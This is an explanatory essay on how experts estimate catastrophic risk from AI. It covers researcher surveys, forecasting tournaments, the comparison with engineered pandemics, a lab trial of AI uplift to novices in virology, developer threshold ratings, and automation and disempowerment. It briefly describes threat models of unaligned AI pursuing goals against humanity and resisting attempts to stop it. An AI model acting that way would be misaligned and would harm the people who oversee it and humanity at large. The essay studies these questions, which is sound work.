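People who build AI are better to ask about it than people who attend conferences about catastrophe, and *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed both. The survey, run in 2012 and 2013, went to four groups: participants at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field, of whom 29 replied. Beckstead and Ord had used its dates for human-level AI.

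In one question, respondents assumed that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. On average they gave 18% to the worst, "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)", and 13% to "on balance bad", for about a one-in-three chance of a bad result. But the groups differed widely, with participants at the general-intelligence conferences giving the worst outcome 24% and the most-cited authors giving it 8%.

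In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The median chance they gave of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%. The Oxford poll produced a similar figure but asked a different question, so the two results don't confirm each other. Grace's respondents had to assume that the AI would exist and judge its effects, with no deadline. The Oxford participants had to estimate the chance that a superintelligent AI would both exist and kill everyone before 2100. Someone who thought the AI had a 60% chance of existing by 2100, and a 5% chance of causing disaster if it did, would have answered 5% in Grace's survey and about 3% in the Oxford poll.

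Grace's group repeated the survey on a larger scale in October 2023. According to AI Impacts, the research organisation behind these surveys, the invitation reached 18,459 working email addresses and 2,778 people responded, a rate of 15%. Nobody knows whether the people who did not respond were less worried than those who did.

One version of the 2023 question asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculated that the middle 90% of the answers ran from 0 to 70%. With a spread that wide, neither the median nor the mean alone is a good summary of what AI researchers think.

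A third way to summarise the survey is to give the share of respondents who saw a substantial risk. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reports that 37.8% to 51.4% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or an equally bad outcome. All three summaries are accurate, and advocates on either side can choose the one that suits their case.

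### Ord's one in ten

The best-known single estimate is Toby Ord's. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, and the chance of one from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human interests, at about one in ten. AI made up more than half of the total risk. He put engineered pandemics at one in thirty, and nuclear war and climate change at one in a thousand each. Ord meant the numbers to show "the right order of magnitude, rather than a more precise probability".

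ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that Ord's total is similar to the 19% estimate from the 2008 poll, and that both are subjective. The similarity is weak corroboration, since Ord worked at the Oxford institute that had published the poll. Aird similarly warns that many of the people in his database had probably seen one another's estimates and talked at length. Estimates can also be miscopied. Aird's entry for synthetic biology in the 2015 report is 0.0001%, one hundredth of the figure Pamlin and Armstrong printed.

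The database also shows that some experts had little confidence in their own numbers. In 2019 Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, estimated that failure to align AI would reduce the expected value of the future by about 10%. He said that he had made the number up and would give different ones if asked again. In 2020 James Fodor, responding to Ord, put the risk at 0.05% over a century. This was one two-hundredth of Ord's estimate, although it covered only one route to disaster. Fodor did not think anyone had enough information for a sensible estimate, and gave one mainly to show how much he disagreed with Ord.

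### The forecasting tournament and the estimates of 2026

One remedy for casual guessing is to make people defend their answers, as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the tournament brought together specialists in the various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods. Hadshar reports that 89 experts and 80 superforecasters worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion.

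The two groups argued for months, with incentives to persuade, but neither moved much towards the other. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a lesser catastrophe, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and about 2%.

The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller and more intensive exercise, reported in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. The worried participants gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. The worried participants were all specialists, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters. Specialists may know things that generalists do not, but people who already fear AI are also more likely to make a career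 of studying it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* separated how fast AI will advance from how dangerous it will be at a given speed, two questions that earlier polls had combined. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years, roughly the threshold that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues had set in 2016. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

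| Median expert's probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The fivefold difference by 2100 suggests that some disagreements about how dangerous AI is come from disagreements about how fast it will progress. The experts explained that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed over whether smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow.

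In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 AI language models the question researchers were asked in 2023. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of them fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower spread than among the human researchers. These answers are not independent evidence, because the models' training data probably included published polls, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk thinks the models could give users the impression of a consensus that does not exist among humans.

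### How the choice of people and words changes the answer

Selection affects all of these figures, most clearly those from events about the danger itself. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a Harvard audience's answers to a question adapted from the 2023 survey, given before the speakers began. The mean was 50.5%, and the median fell between 40 and 60%, around ten times the researchers' median. The slightly altered wording and the gap of more than two years may explain some of the difference, but the audience had also chosen to attend an event about extinction from AI. The Oxford poll had the same weakness. In February 2026, 59 people who attended a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause.

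The format of the answer can affect an estimate even more than the choice of respondents. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents gave a percentage, but one in 15 million when they gave odds of one in some number. The first figure is 750,000 times the second. Few people have much practice with tiny probabilities, and on a percentage scale 1% already feels close to nothing. The Oxford poll, the surveys of researchers and most of the later studies used percentages.

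Headlines also tend to leave out what event a probability refers to and what period it covers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports on a panel of 272 experts that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran in 2026. In that study, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts judged most of their 24 categories of risk more than 10% likely to reach that level within five years. The 2016 definition requires more than 800 times as many deaths as the study's threshold of a million.

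The periods the estimates cover vary just as much. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported an estimate from a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. According to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, the estimate covered the next ten years. Ord's one in ten covered a century and included catastrophes that leave survivors, so the researcher's claim is much stronger than the two percentages suggest.

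*The AI Risk Spectrum (2025)* lists estimates by prominent people that range from less than 0.01% (the AI scientist Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). The people on the list do disagree, but the range doesn't measure how much, because some meant extinction and others meant any permanent loss of human control.

Even specialists in forecasting have mislabelled an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of members would later choose the rapid scenario as the best description of AI in 2030, and the average expert guessed 23%. The first report presented this as the probability of rapid progress, although it was a guess about other people's opinions. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected, according to the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.

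### Whether anyone can check or use such numbers

AI forecasters can build a track record on short-term questions, as weather forecasters do with daily rain. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares one year's predictions with what happened. But skill at predicting next year's test scores may not carry over to predicting human extinction, where no track record is possible because nobody would be left to check the forecasts.

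Human survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence about which forecasters had judged the risk from AI better. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 99.62% probability that humanity would survive that risk, and its AI experts gave 97%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only about 1.03 to 1. In the smaller exercise, it would favour the sceptical group over the worried group by about 1.25 to 1.

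Rowe and Beard reviewed the alternatives to simple opinion. Researchers can extrapolate from historical records, as they do for volcanoes, or use near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis to help estimate the probability of nuclear war. Historical records work less well for the worst disasters because they undercount events that leave no observers. The usual approach in the field is Bayesian, which treats a probability as a degree of belief and updates it as evidence arrives, but it still needs a starting value.

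Rowe and Beard still wanted wider use of expert elicitation, along with rankings of the methods behind each number and explicit measures of confidence. In a 2020 journal version written with James Fox, they found no single best method, but complained that the field often relied on poorly executed estimates when better methods were available.

How accurate a probability needs to be depends on its use. An insurer predicting losses needs a good estimate, while a government choosing between dangers may only need to rank them. People who want to coordinate their work can manage with an upper limit that everyone accepts. A figure made for one purpose can mislead when used for another, as can happen with the Stern Review's 0.1% a year, which was an assumption for discounting in climate economics. Some questions need no probability. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving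 systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

Pamlin and Armstrong defended their table by arguing that a rough number gives others something to correct. The argument has merit, because Ord and Fodor could both have called the risk "small but serious", which would have hidden a factor of two hundred between their estimates. People who refuse to state a probability still have to decide how much money and attention a danger deserves, and that decision implies an estimate. Rowe and Beard accept part of the argument, but warn that an overconfident number can lead to worse decisions than no number, especially if it only repeats existing biases.

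The defence is strongest when the ranking of risks matters more than their size. Even a sceptic's estimate seems to put AI well ahead of asteroids, since Fodor's 0.05% is nearly four hundred times the 0.00013% that Pamlin and Armstrong gave for an infinite impact from an asteroid. But the AI figure is a judgement, unlike the calculated asteroid figure, and judgements of very small risks depend heavily on how people express them. When respondents gave odds, their median estimate for extinction from all causes was one in 15 million, which is lower than the asteroid figure alone.

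## AI beside engineered pathogens: what the comparison rests on

The assessments usually discussed AI together with engineered pathogens, which are disease-causing organisms that people have deliberately altered or built, for example to spread more easily. Most people can picture an epidemic far more easily than a catastrophe caused by AI, so it matters how alike the two dangers are.

### Shared features

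Both technologies are dual-use, meaning they can be used for good or harm. The Future of Humanity Institute expected the same methods in synthetic biology to produce both life-saving treatments and designed pandemics. It also expected large benefits from AI. A ban on either would remove the benefits along with the danger, and the institute asked for monitoring and a stronger safety culture instead.

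People create both AI and engineered pathogens, and an engineered disease could be worse than any natural one. The Global Priorities Project thought a natural pandemic was very unlikely to wipe out humanity. Of 833 recorded extinctions of plant and animal species since 1500, researchers had attributed only 31, or just under 4%, to infectious disease. Very deadly diseases also tend to kill their hosts before they can spread, but genetic engineering might remove that limit.

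Artificial intelligence and biotechnology were both improving quickly. In 2017 the Global Priorities Project considered it nearly impossible to make a pathogen that could destroy humanity's long-term future, but the cost of biotechnology was falling fast and more people had the necessary skills and laboratories. The project also expected machines to outperform people in a growing number of fields. Neither technology had yet caused a global catastrophe, so both fears were extrapolated from growing capability.

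The Global Priorities Project found few existing rules or institutions that governments could apply to either superintelligence or engineered pandemics, and compared the situation to the first years of nuclear weapons. The Future of Humanity Institute argued that such rules were scarce because everyone benefits when a global catastrophe is prevented, so no single country gains enough from prevention to pay for it. It added that the costs of regulation fall on a few industries that can lobby against it, while many of the people it would protect have not been born.

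However, a treaty had banned biological weapons since 1975, and the World Health Organization coordinated international rules on epidemics. AI had no comparable treaty or agency.

### Synthetic biology in the 2015 report

Many experts considered synthetic biology the most serious future risk, according to a 2015 Global Challenges Foundation report by Pamlin and Armstrong. They thought one of the field's most damaging products would be a pathogen that attacked people or a vital part of the ecosystem, such as rice, which supplies a fifth of the calories humans eat. Such a pathogen might come from an army, a terrorist group, a company sabotaging a rival's products or a laboratory accident.

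An engineered pandemic, like a natural one, would cause mass deaths, then economic and political instability, and possibly the collapse of civilisation. Pamlin and Armstrong expected some people to survive even a perfectly engineered disease, at least in isolated places. Extinction would follow only if the survivors were too few and scattered to recover before another disaster killed them.

They named five factors that would decide how likely and how bad the outcome would be:

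- how destructive synthetic biology can be, especially in the most extreme cases
- whether governments manage to regulate the field, or the field manages to regulate itself
- whether it leads to a new era of biological warfare
- whether defenders can use the same tools to create effective countermeasures
- how dangerous it is to rely on synthetic biologists to estimate the danger of their own work.

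These questions are mostly about how people will use a technology whose basic workings they understand. The corresponding questions about AI are mostly about what the technology will be, including how intelligent the machines will become and whether one of them will dominate. Pamlin and Armstrong called synthetic biology the most uncertain of all the risks, but elsewhere they said the same of AI. They probably had different kinds of uncertainty in mind, since they did not know how large the danger from synthetic biology was, but did not even know what form a dangerous AI would take.

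A dispute over bird flu experiments lay behind much of this discussion. In two experiments in 2011, scientists made a bird flu virus transmissible between ferrets and, Pamlin and Armstrong inferred, between people. Critics feared that terrorists or weapons programmes would use the results, and some wanted the papers withheld in part or in full. In January 2012 researchers in the field declared a voluntary moratorium, which they lifted a year later. Many scientists, including other virologists, condemned the decision to resume.

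Pamlin and Armstrong took this criticism as strong evidence that resuming the work was dangerous. They argued that people are seldom impartial about their own field, so it means more when specialists call its work unsafe. The argument is reasonable, but it shows how worried virologists were, not how likely an accident was.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, estimated that each year of such research in one laboratory would cause 180 to 1,100 deaths on average, even with a rapid quarantine. This average combines a large chance that nothing happens with a small chance of a very deadly escape.

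In 2017, the Global Priorities Project cited the same line of research as proof that scientists could give pathogens dangerous new features. It called the result "human-transmissible avian flu", which overstates the evidence, because the experiments showed transmission in ferrets, not humans.

### Data, causes and aims

Epidemics have happened throughout history, so researchers can study their sizes. Pamlin and Armstrong reported that deaths from many plagues follow a power law with an exponent of 0.26. If the exponent describes the share of epidemics above a given size, then raising the size tenfold leaves

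10⁻⁰·²⁶ ≈ 55% of them.

The formula implies that of 100 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, about 55 would kill more than 10,000 and about 17 would kill more than a million. The few largest would therefore account for most of the deaths. But it also implies that almost three would kill more than a billion people, and no epidemic in history has come close to that. The formula must therefore fail somewhere among the largest epidemics, which are the ones that matter for a global catastrophe. Pamlin and Armstrong acknowledged that estimates of the extremes rest on very few cases, and that modern travel and medicine make old epidemics a less reliable guide.

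AI lacked even poor data of this kind. When Farquhar told the International Business Times that unlikely catastrophes do happen, he gave the Spanish flu of 1918 as his example, and he could not have given one involving AI.

Doctors know how a pandemic causes harm. A pathogen infects people, they pass it on, and some of them die. Each step suggests a countermeasure, such as early detection, quarantine or a vaccine. An engineered pathogen would follow the same steps, which is why Pamlin and Armstrong described its basic sequence as relatively well known. They could not describe such a sequence for AI, and thought that general protective measures would do little against an intelligent opponent, except perhaps after a conflict.

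Engineered pathogens and AI also differ in who could cause a catastrophe with them. The Future of Humanity Institute pointed out that nuclear weapons require rare materials that governments can control, whereas small countries or even terrorist groups could easily obtain the new technologies once they existed. This description of the new technologies fits pathogens well, but not the institute's main scenario for AI, in which a single country or group gains a decisive advantage. Governments would have to watch many small laboratories to guard against pathogens, but a few leading developers to guard against the AI scenario.

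The AI that Pamlin and Armstrong feared would pursue goals and could respond to attempts to stop it, whereas a pathogen has no aims. People may release a pathogen for a purpose, and it may evolve, but it does not look for survivors or plan around a quarantine.

### The two rows of the 2008 poll

The participants in the Oxford poll seem to have pictured the two dangers this way. The table below shows three of the rows Sandberg and Bostrom published and, for each, the extinction median divided by the median for a billion deaths.

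| Danger before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | Extinction ÷ 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 0.01 |
| Single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 0.2 |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 1 |

Respondents' median estimate of the risk of a million deaths was three times as high for an engineered pandemic as for AI, but their median estimate of the risk of extinction was two and a half times as high for AI. They apparently thought of an engineered pandemic as a disease that could vary widely in size and would usually leave some survivors, and of an AI disaster as all or nothing.

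It is tempting to read the last column as a conditional probability, so that an AI that killed a billion people would be certain to kill everyone, while an engineered pandemic that did so would have a one-in-five chance. For a single respondent, that division would be correct. Everyone who expects extinction also expects at least a billion deaths, so the chance of extinction given a billion deaths is the first probability divided by the second. But medians from a group do not work this way. Suppose that five people gave these answers about AI:

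| Respondent | 1 billion dead | Extinction | Extinction given 1 billion dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| B | 2% | 0.02% | 1% |
| C | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| D | 50% | 6% | 12% |
| E | 80% | 8% | 10% |

Both medians are 5%, as in the real poll. But only C thinks a billion deaths would mean extinction, and the median of the last column is 10%. Sandberg and Bostrom also omitted blank answers, so the poll's two medians may come from different groups of people.

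The questions also differed in wording, since the AI question covered everyone killed by AI while the pandemic question covered only the single biggest engineered pandemic. Deaths from several smaller engineered pandemics therefore could not be combined to reach a billion. The contrast between the rows is large enough to suggest that respondents really did imagine the two dangers differently, but it does not establish the odds of surviving either.

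The 2015 figures have a similar pattern. For a natural pandemic, Pamlin and Armstrong's probability of reaching the infinite threshold was 50,000 times their probability of an infinite impact. For synthetic biology, it was 100 times. They thought natural pathogens were unlikely to cause lasting devastation, whereas people could keep upgrading a designed one. For AI, the two probabilities were equal, and both came largely from the poll.

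### AI as help for people making pathogens

The early assessments mostly listed AI and engineered pathogens as separate risks, but the Global Priorities Project noted in 2017 that superintelligence could worsen other existential risks by helping people create and use other dangerous technologies. This connection has since become a central concern in AI safety testing. It does not require superintelligence, because a chatbot that taught beginners to make a dangerous virus would be enough.

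Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much language models help novices in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, but only a randomly chosen half could use AI. That half had the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

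Between June and August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks that together modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They were trying to produce a harmless virus that laboratories use routinely. Nobody taught them the techniques or gave them written procedures, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

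The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains. AI seemed to help with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without it, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The group with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

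A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. So few people in either group finished that, if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have detected it only about 36% of the time. The results make a very large benefit for the average beginner unlikely, but a moderate one remains quite possible.

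The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, including obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. But participants had only a four-hour introduction to using AI, and models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues therefore warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The average result for beginners is also weak evidence of what a few skilled and determined people could do.

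Developers publish their own judgements in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and the safety tests that informed its release. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, the company could not rule out that Opus 4 had enough weapons-related ability to require stricter safeguards, so it released the model with them. Participants in the trial used models from the same series. Anthropic's precaution is compatible with the trial's result, which did not rule out a moderate danger either.

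By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. The lower one, CB-1, concerns help with making existing weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with making new ones. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. Hong's trial tested beginners with older models, so it does not contradict this.

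The cards for other models that year were less worrying. In June Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5 would give only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons. In July it placed Claude Opus 5 between the lower and higher thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes extra safeguards that prevent the general-use version from performing certain tasks in biology and other dual-use fields.

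OpenAI uses a different scale. TokenFeed's *OpenAI's fastest model is now a biosecurity concern* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant was the first of the company's fast "Instant" models to be rated "High" for biological and chemical capability.

These thresholds describe what a model could help somebody do, not how likely anybody is to do it, so they are not directly comparable with the percentages of 2008 and 2015. The developers are also judging their own products, much like the synthetic biologists whose impartiality Pamlin and Armstrong questioned.

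The definitions can change as well. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic's higher threshold used to refer to helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. The revised threshold requires that a model be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the new threshold appears harder to meet.

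## When economic disruption would count as a global catastrophe

The 2016 sentence about AI causing "massive disruption" in the longer run could refer to unemployment and inequality, a collapse of the economic system, people's loss of influence over the economy and government, or mass death. Only mass death meets the 2016 test for a global catastrophe without further argument.

| Outcome | A tenth of humanity dies, or a comparable impact (2016) | Infinite impact (2015) |
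|---|---|---|
| Unemployment and inequality | No, unless they lead to something worse | No |
| Collapse of the economic system | Only if hunger, disease or violence follows on a vast scale, or the damage counts as comparable | Only if civilisation falls into great suffering and never recovers |
| Loss of economic and political influence | Not on deaths, but perhaps as a comparable impact | Not while people live comfortably |
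| Mass death | Yes, from about 830 million deaths today | Only if nobody survives or civilisation never recovers |

An outcome in which people lived comfortably but had no power could count as an existential catastrophe if the loss of influence were permanent, but it would not count as an infinite impact.

Under the looser 2008 definition, a loss of $10 trillion was enough to count as a global catastrophe. The world economy produced about $75 trillion in 2015, so a slump that cut one year's output by about 13% would have qualified even if nobody died.

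### The economic path in the 2015 report

In the Global Challenges Foundation's 2015 report, Pamlin and Armstrong described a route to economic disruption that does not require superintelligence:

1. Somebody builds software that can do a job with human-like skill.
2. Its owners train it for particular professions and copy it at will.
3. The copies replace most human labour.
4. Mass unemployment may lead to economic collapse, and people may become redundant.

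The second step makes AI different from earlier machines. A hospital that needs a hundred more radiologists must wait years for people to train, but it could run more copies of a trained program almost at once. If an AI accountant cost $3 an hour to run and worked as well as a person, employers would have little commercial reason to pay a human accountant much more than that. Retraining would help workers only until someone built software for their new jobs too.

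Pamlin and Armstrong expected economic dislocation even if an intelligence explosion were impossible. They thought there would then be many AIs of different abilities, and that the other main dangers would be AI-enabled warfare and whatever technologies the AIs made possible.

If mass unemployment from automation made an economy collapse, the cause would be a lack of customers, since machines would still produce goods, and probably more of them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, note that wages have made up about 60% of US output for over a century, while consumer spending makes up about 70%. If wages disappeared and no other income replaced them, companies would lose most of their buyers. Some economic models predict that automation first raises output and later lowers wages and consumption. But a country whose people cannot afford the goods it produces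 is easier to rescue than one with no food.

We can learn almost nothing about the path from economic disruption to global catastrophe from the probabilities in the 2015 report, because its range for AI rested largely on a poll about superintelligence and it gave no estimate for global system collapse.

### How many jobs AI could take

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) placed 47% of US employment at high risk of computerisation, the most famous estimate in the 2010s debate on automation.

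They used a US government database that describes the skills and tasks in each occupation. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as either fully automatable or not, choosing those they were most confident about. They then trained a statistical model on these labels, using nine measures of abilities and working conditions that were difficult for computers, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. The model gave each of 702 occupations a score, *f*, and converted it into a probability:

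P = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶠ)

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of 0.85 gives 70%. Frey and Osborne counted every occupation above 70% as high risk. These occupations employed 47% of the workers in their data, about 65 million people.

The 47% figure is the share of employment in occupations at high risk of automation, not a prediction that 47% of jobs will disappear. If every occupation in a country had a 71% probability of automation, the same method would put 100% of its employment at high risk. The estimate concerned what was technically possible "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". Frey and Osborne explicitly did not try to estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate, which would also depend on wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance. Frey later told the New Statesman that people had misunderstood this distinction.

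They checked the model by training it on half of the labels and testing whether it could reproduce the other half. It scored almost 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers' judgements were therefore consistent with one another, but the test could not show whether they were right about the future.

One objection was that people with the same job title do different work. Some bookkeepers mostly enter figures, while others spend much of the week advising clients. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) accounted for these differences and found that only 9% of jobs were automatable across 21 mostly rich countries. The share was 6% in Korea and 12% in Austria.

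A later study by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, put the share of jobs at high risk of automation at 14%. It gave a further 32% of jobs a risk of between 50 and 70%, according to IFOW's *Automation and the future of work*, an article in which Frey and Osborne responded to the competing estimates in 2018. Lowering the cut-off for "high risk" from 70 to 50% would therefore more than triple the OECD's figure, to 46%. Much of the public argument was about headline numbers that depended on the choice of cut-off.

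Actual employment has followed the risk scores only loosely. ITIF's *Oops the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022) compares the scores with changes in US employment from 2013 to the end of 2021. The number of insurance underwriters, who had the highest risk score, grew by 16.4%, while the number of recreational therapists, who had the lowest, fell by 8.9%. Across all occupations, the correlation between predicted risk and job losses was 0.26, so the scores accounted for about 7% of the variation. *Behind the headline number*, a review of the 2013 study, also criticized its method and its fit to later events. However, eight years is shorter than the "decade or two" that Frey and Osborne envisaged.

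The economist Wim Naudé reviewed the wider evidence and concluded that massive job losses were not imminent. Naudé (2019), in *The Race against the Robots and the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake*, gave five reasons:

- The alarming estimates depended heavily on their assumptions.
- Automation often takes over some of a worker's tasks and leaves the rest of the job.
- Cheaper production can raise demand and create work elsewhere. One study credited automation with 1.5 million net new jobs in Europe between 1999 and 2010.
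- Companies adopt AI slowly because it is expensive and complicated.
- Progress in AI seemed to be slowing, and some people expected another "AI winter", a period when interest and funding dry up.

The last reason has failed completely. The others have held up better, but most of the evidence for them came from older forms of automation, and Naudé acknowledged that hard evidence on AI was lacking. His reassurance also applied mainly to advanced economies.

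The 2013 study's view of which work was safe from AI also looks out of date now. Frey and Osborne thought that creative and social skills would protect jobs for a decade or two. They gave mathematicians as an example and noted that chat programs still could not pass for human. AI systems in 2026 do mathematics and hold conversations.

AI has not caused mass unemployment. Its effect on particular job cuts is hard to measure, because companies that blame AI for lay-offs may also have made bad business decisions. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the true cause may matter less politically than whom the public blames. The evidence so far suggests that employment responds much more slowly than the technology advances. It is unclear how long that will last, particularly if it becomes easier for companies to use AI without reorganising around it.

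### From unemployment to mass death

Even if AI replaced most workers, several more things would have to go wrong before a tenth of humanity died. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that each step in such a chain needs its own evidence. A financial collapse or a regional war does not by itself imply extinction, since people live in many places and circumstances and some could adapt.

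Economic disruption from AI would become a global catastrophe only if redistribution failed. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a path in which widespread use of AI leads to job losses, which leave people unable to afford basic necessities. That would happen only if they had no other adequate income. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and pays 60 of them in wages. If AI doubled production to 200 and wages fell to zero, a 30% tax on total output would be enough to give people the same 60 units.

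Redistribution works if the output and the unemployed are in the same country. But Naudé reports that firms in the United States, China and the European Union received 93% of venture capital for AI. He also cites an estimate that robots reduced employment by up to 14% in emerging economies between 2005 and 2014, compared with less than 0.5% in advanced ones. About a third of the decline in emerging economies came from companies in rich countries sending less work abroad. When a country's factories and call centres lose their foreign customers to automation, its government cannot easily tax the machines abroad that replaced its workers. Redistribution between countries therefore looks much more likely to fail than redistribution within a rich one.

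States could also break down. Governments that rely on taxing wages would lose revenue just as more people needed help. If they could no longer maintain order or keep food, fuel and medicine moving, hunger and disease could kill on a large scale. However, Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to give governments more powerful surveillance and security forces, which would make repression easier and collapse less likely.

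War is the third possibility. Jedlička points to the Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the riots against threshing machines in the 1830s. Both had mostly short-lived effects. He thinks AI could produce a larger conflict between people whose income depends on it and people who have lost their work to it. Many of those who lost their work would be skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise.

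Still, the 2016 threshold, the death of 10% of the world's population, is very high. The Second World War killed roughly 3%. A war over automation would probably have to involve nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens to reach 10%, and an assessor might then count the deaths under one of those headings. On that reasoning, unemployment caused by AI would not need its own entry, just as population growth did not get one in 2015.

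Economic disruption is therefore a weak reason to list AI as a separate catastrophe, though it is a reasonable one to worry more about the dangers already listed.

### Gradual disempowerment

People might also lose their influence permanently without a war or an economic collapse. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment. They think economies and governments serve people fairly well at present partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because these systems need human labour. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security forces, and those people can refuse orders.

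If AI did the work that people do now, rulers and companies would have less reason to keep people healthy, educated or content. Those that kept humans in charge might fall behind competitors that did not. Losses in one area would spread to others. For example, companies could use their profits from AI to lobby for laws that favoured more automation.

Kulveit's group compares this with rentier states, which rely largely on income such as oil revenue and less on taxing their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) extends the comparison, claiming that most people in states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries. Their example suggests that losing political influence need not leave people destitute, because a government can still provide for them.

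Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today while AI systems make a growing share of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Absolute disempowerment could meet both the 2016 threshold and the test for infinite impact. Relative disempowerment would not meet either one on the basis of deaths or suffering, and would be an existential catastrophe only if it were permanent.

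A few years of healthy wages would be only weak evidence against either version. In one simplified model, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete.

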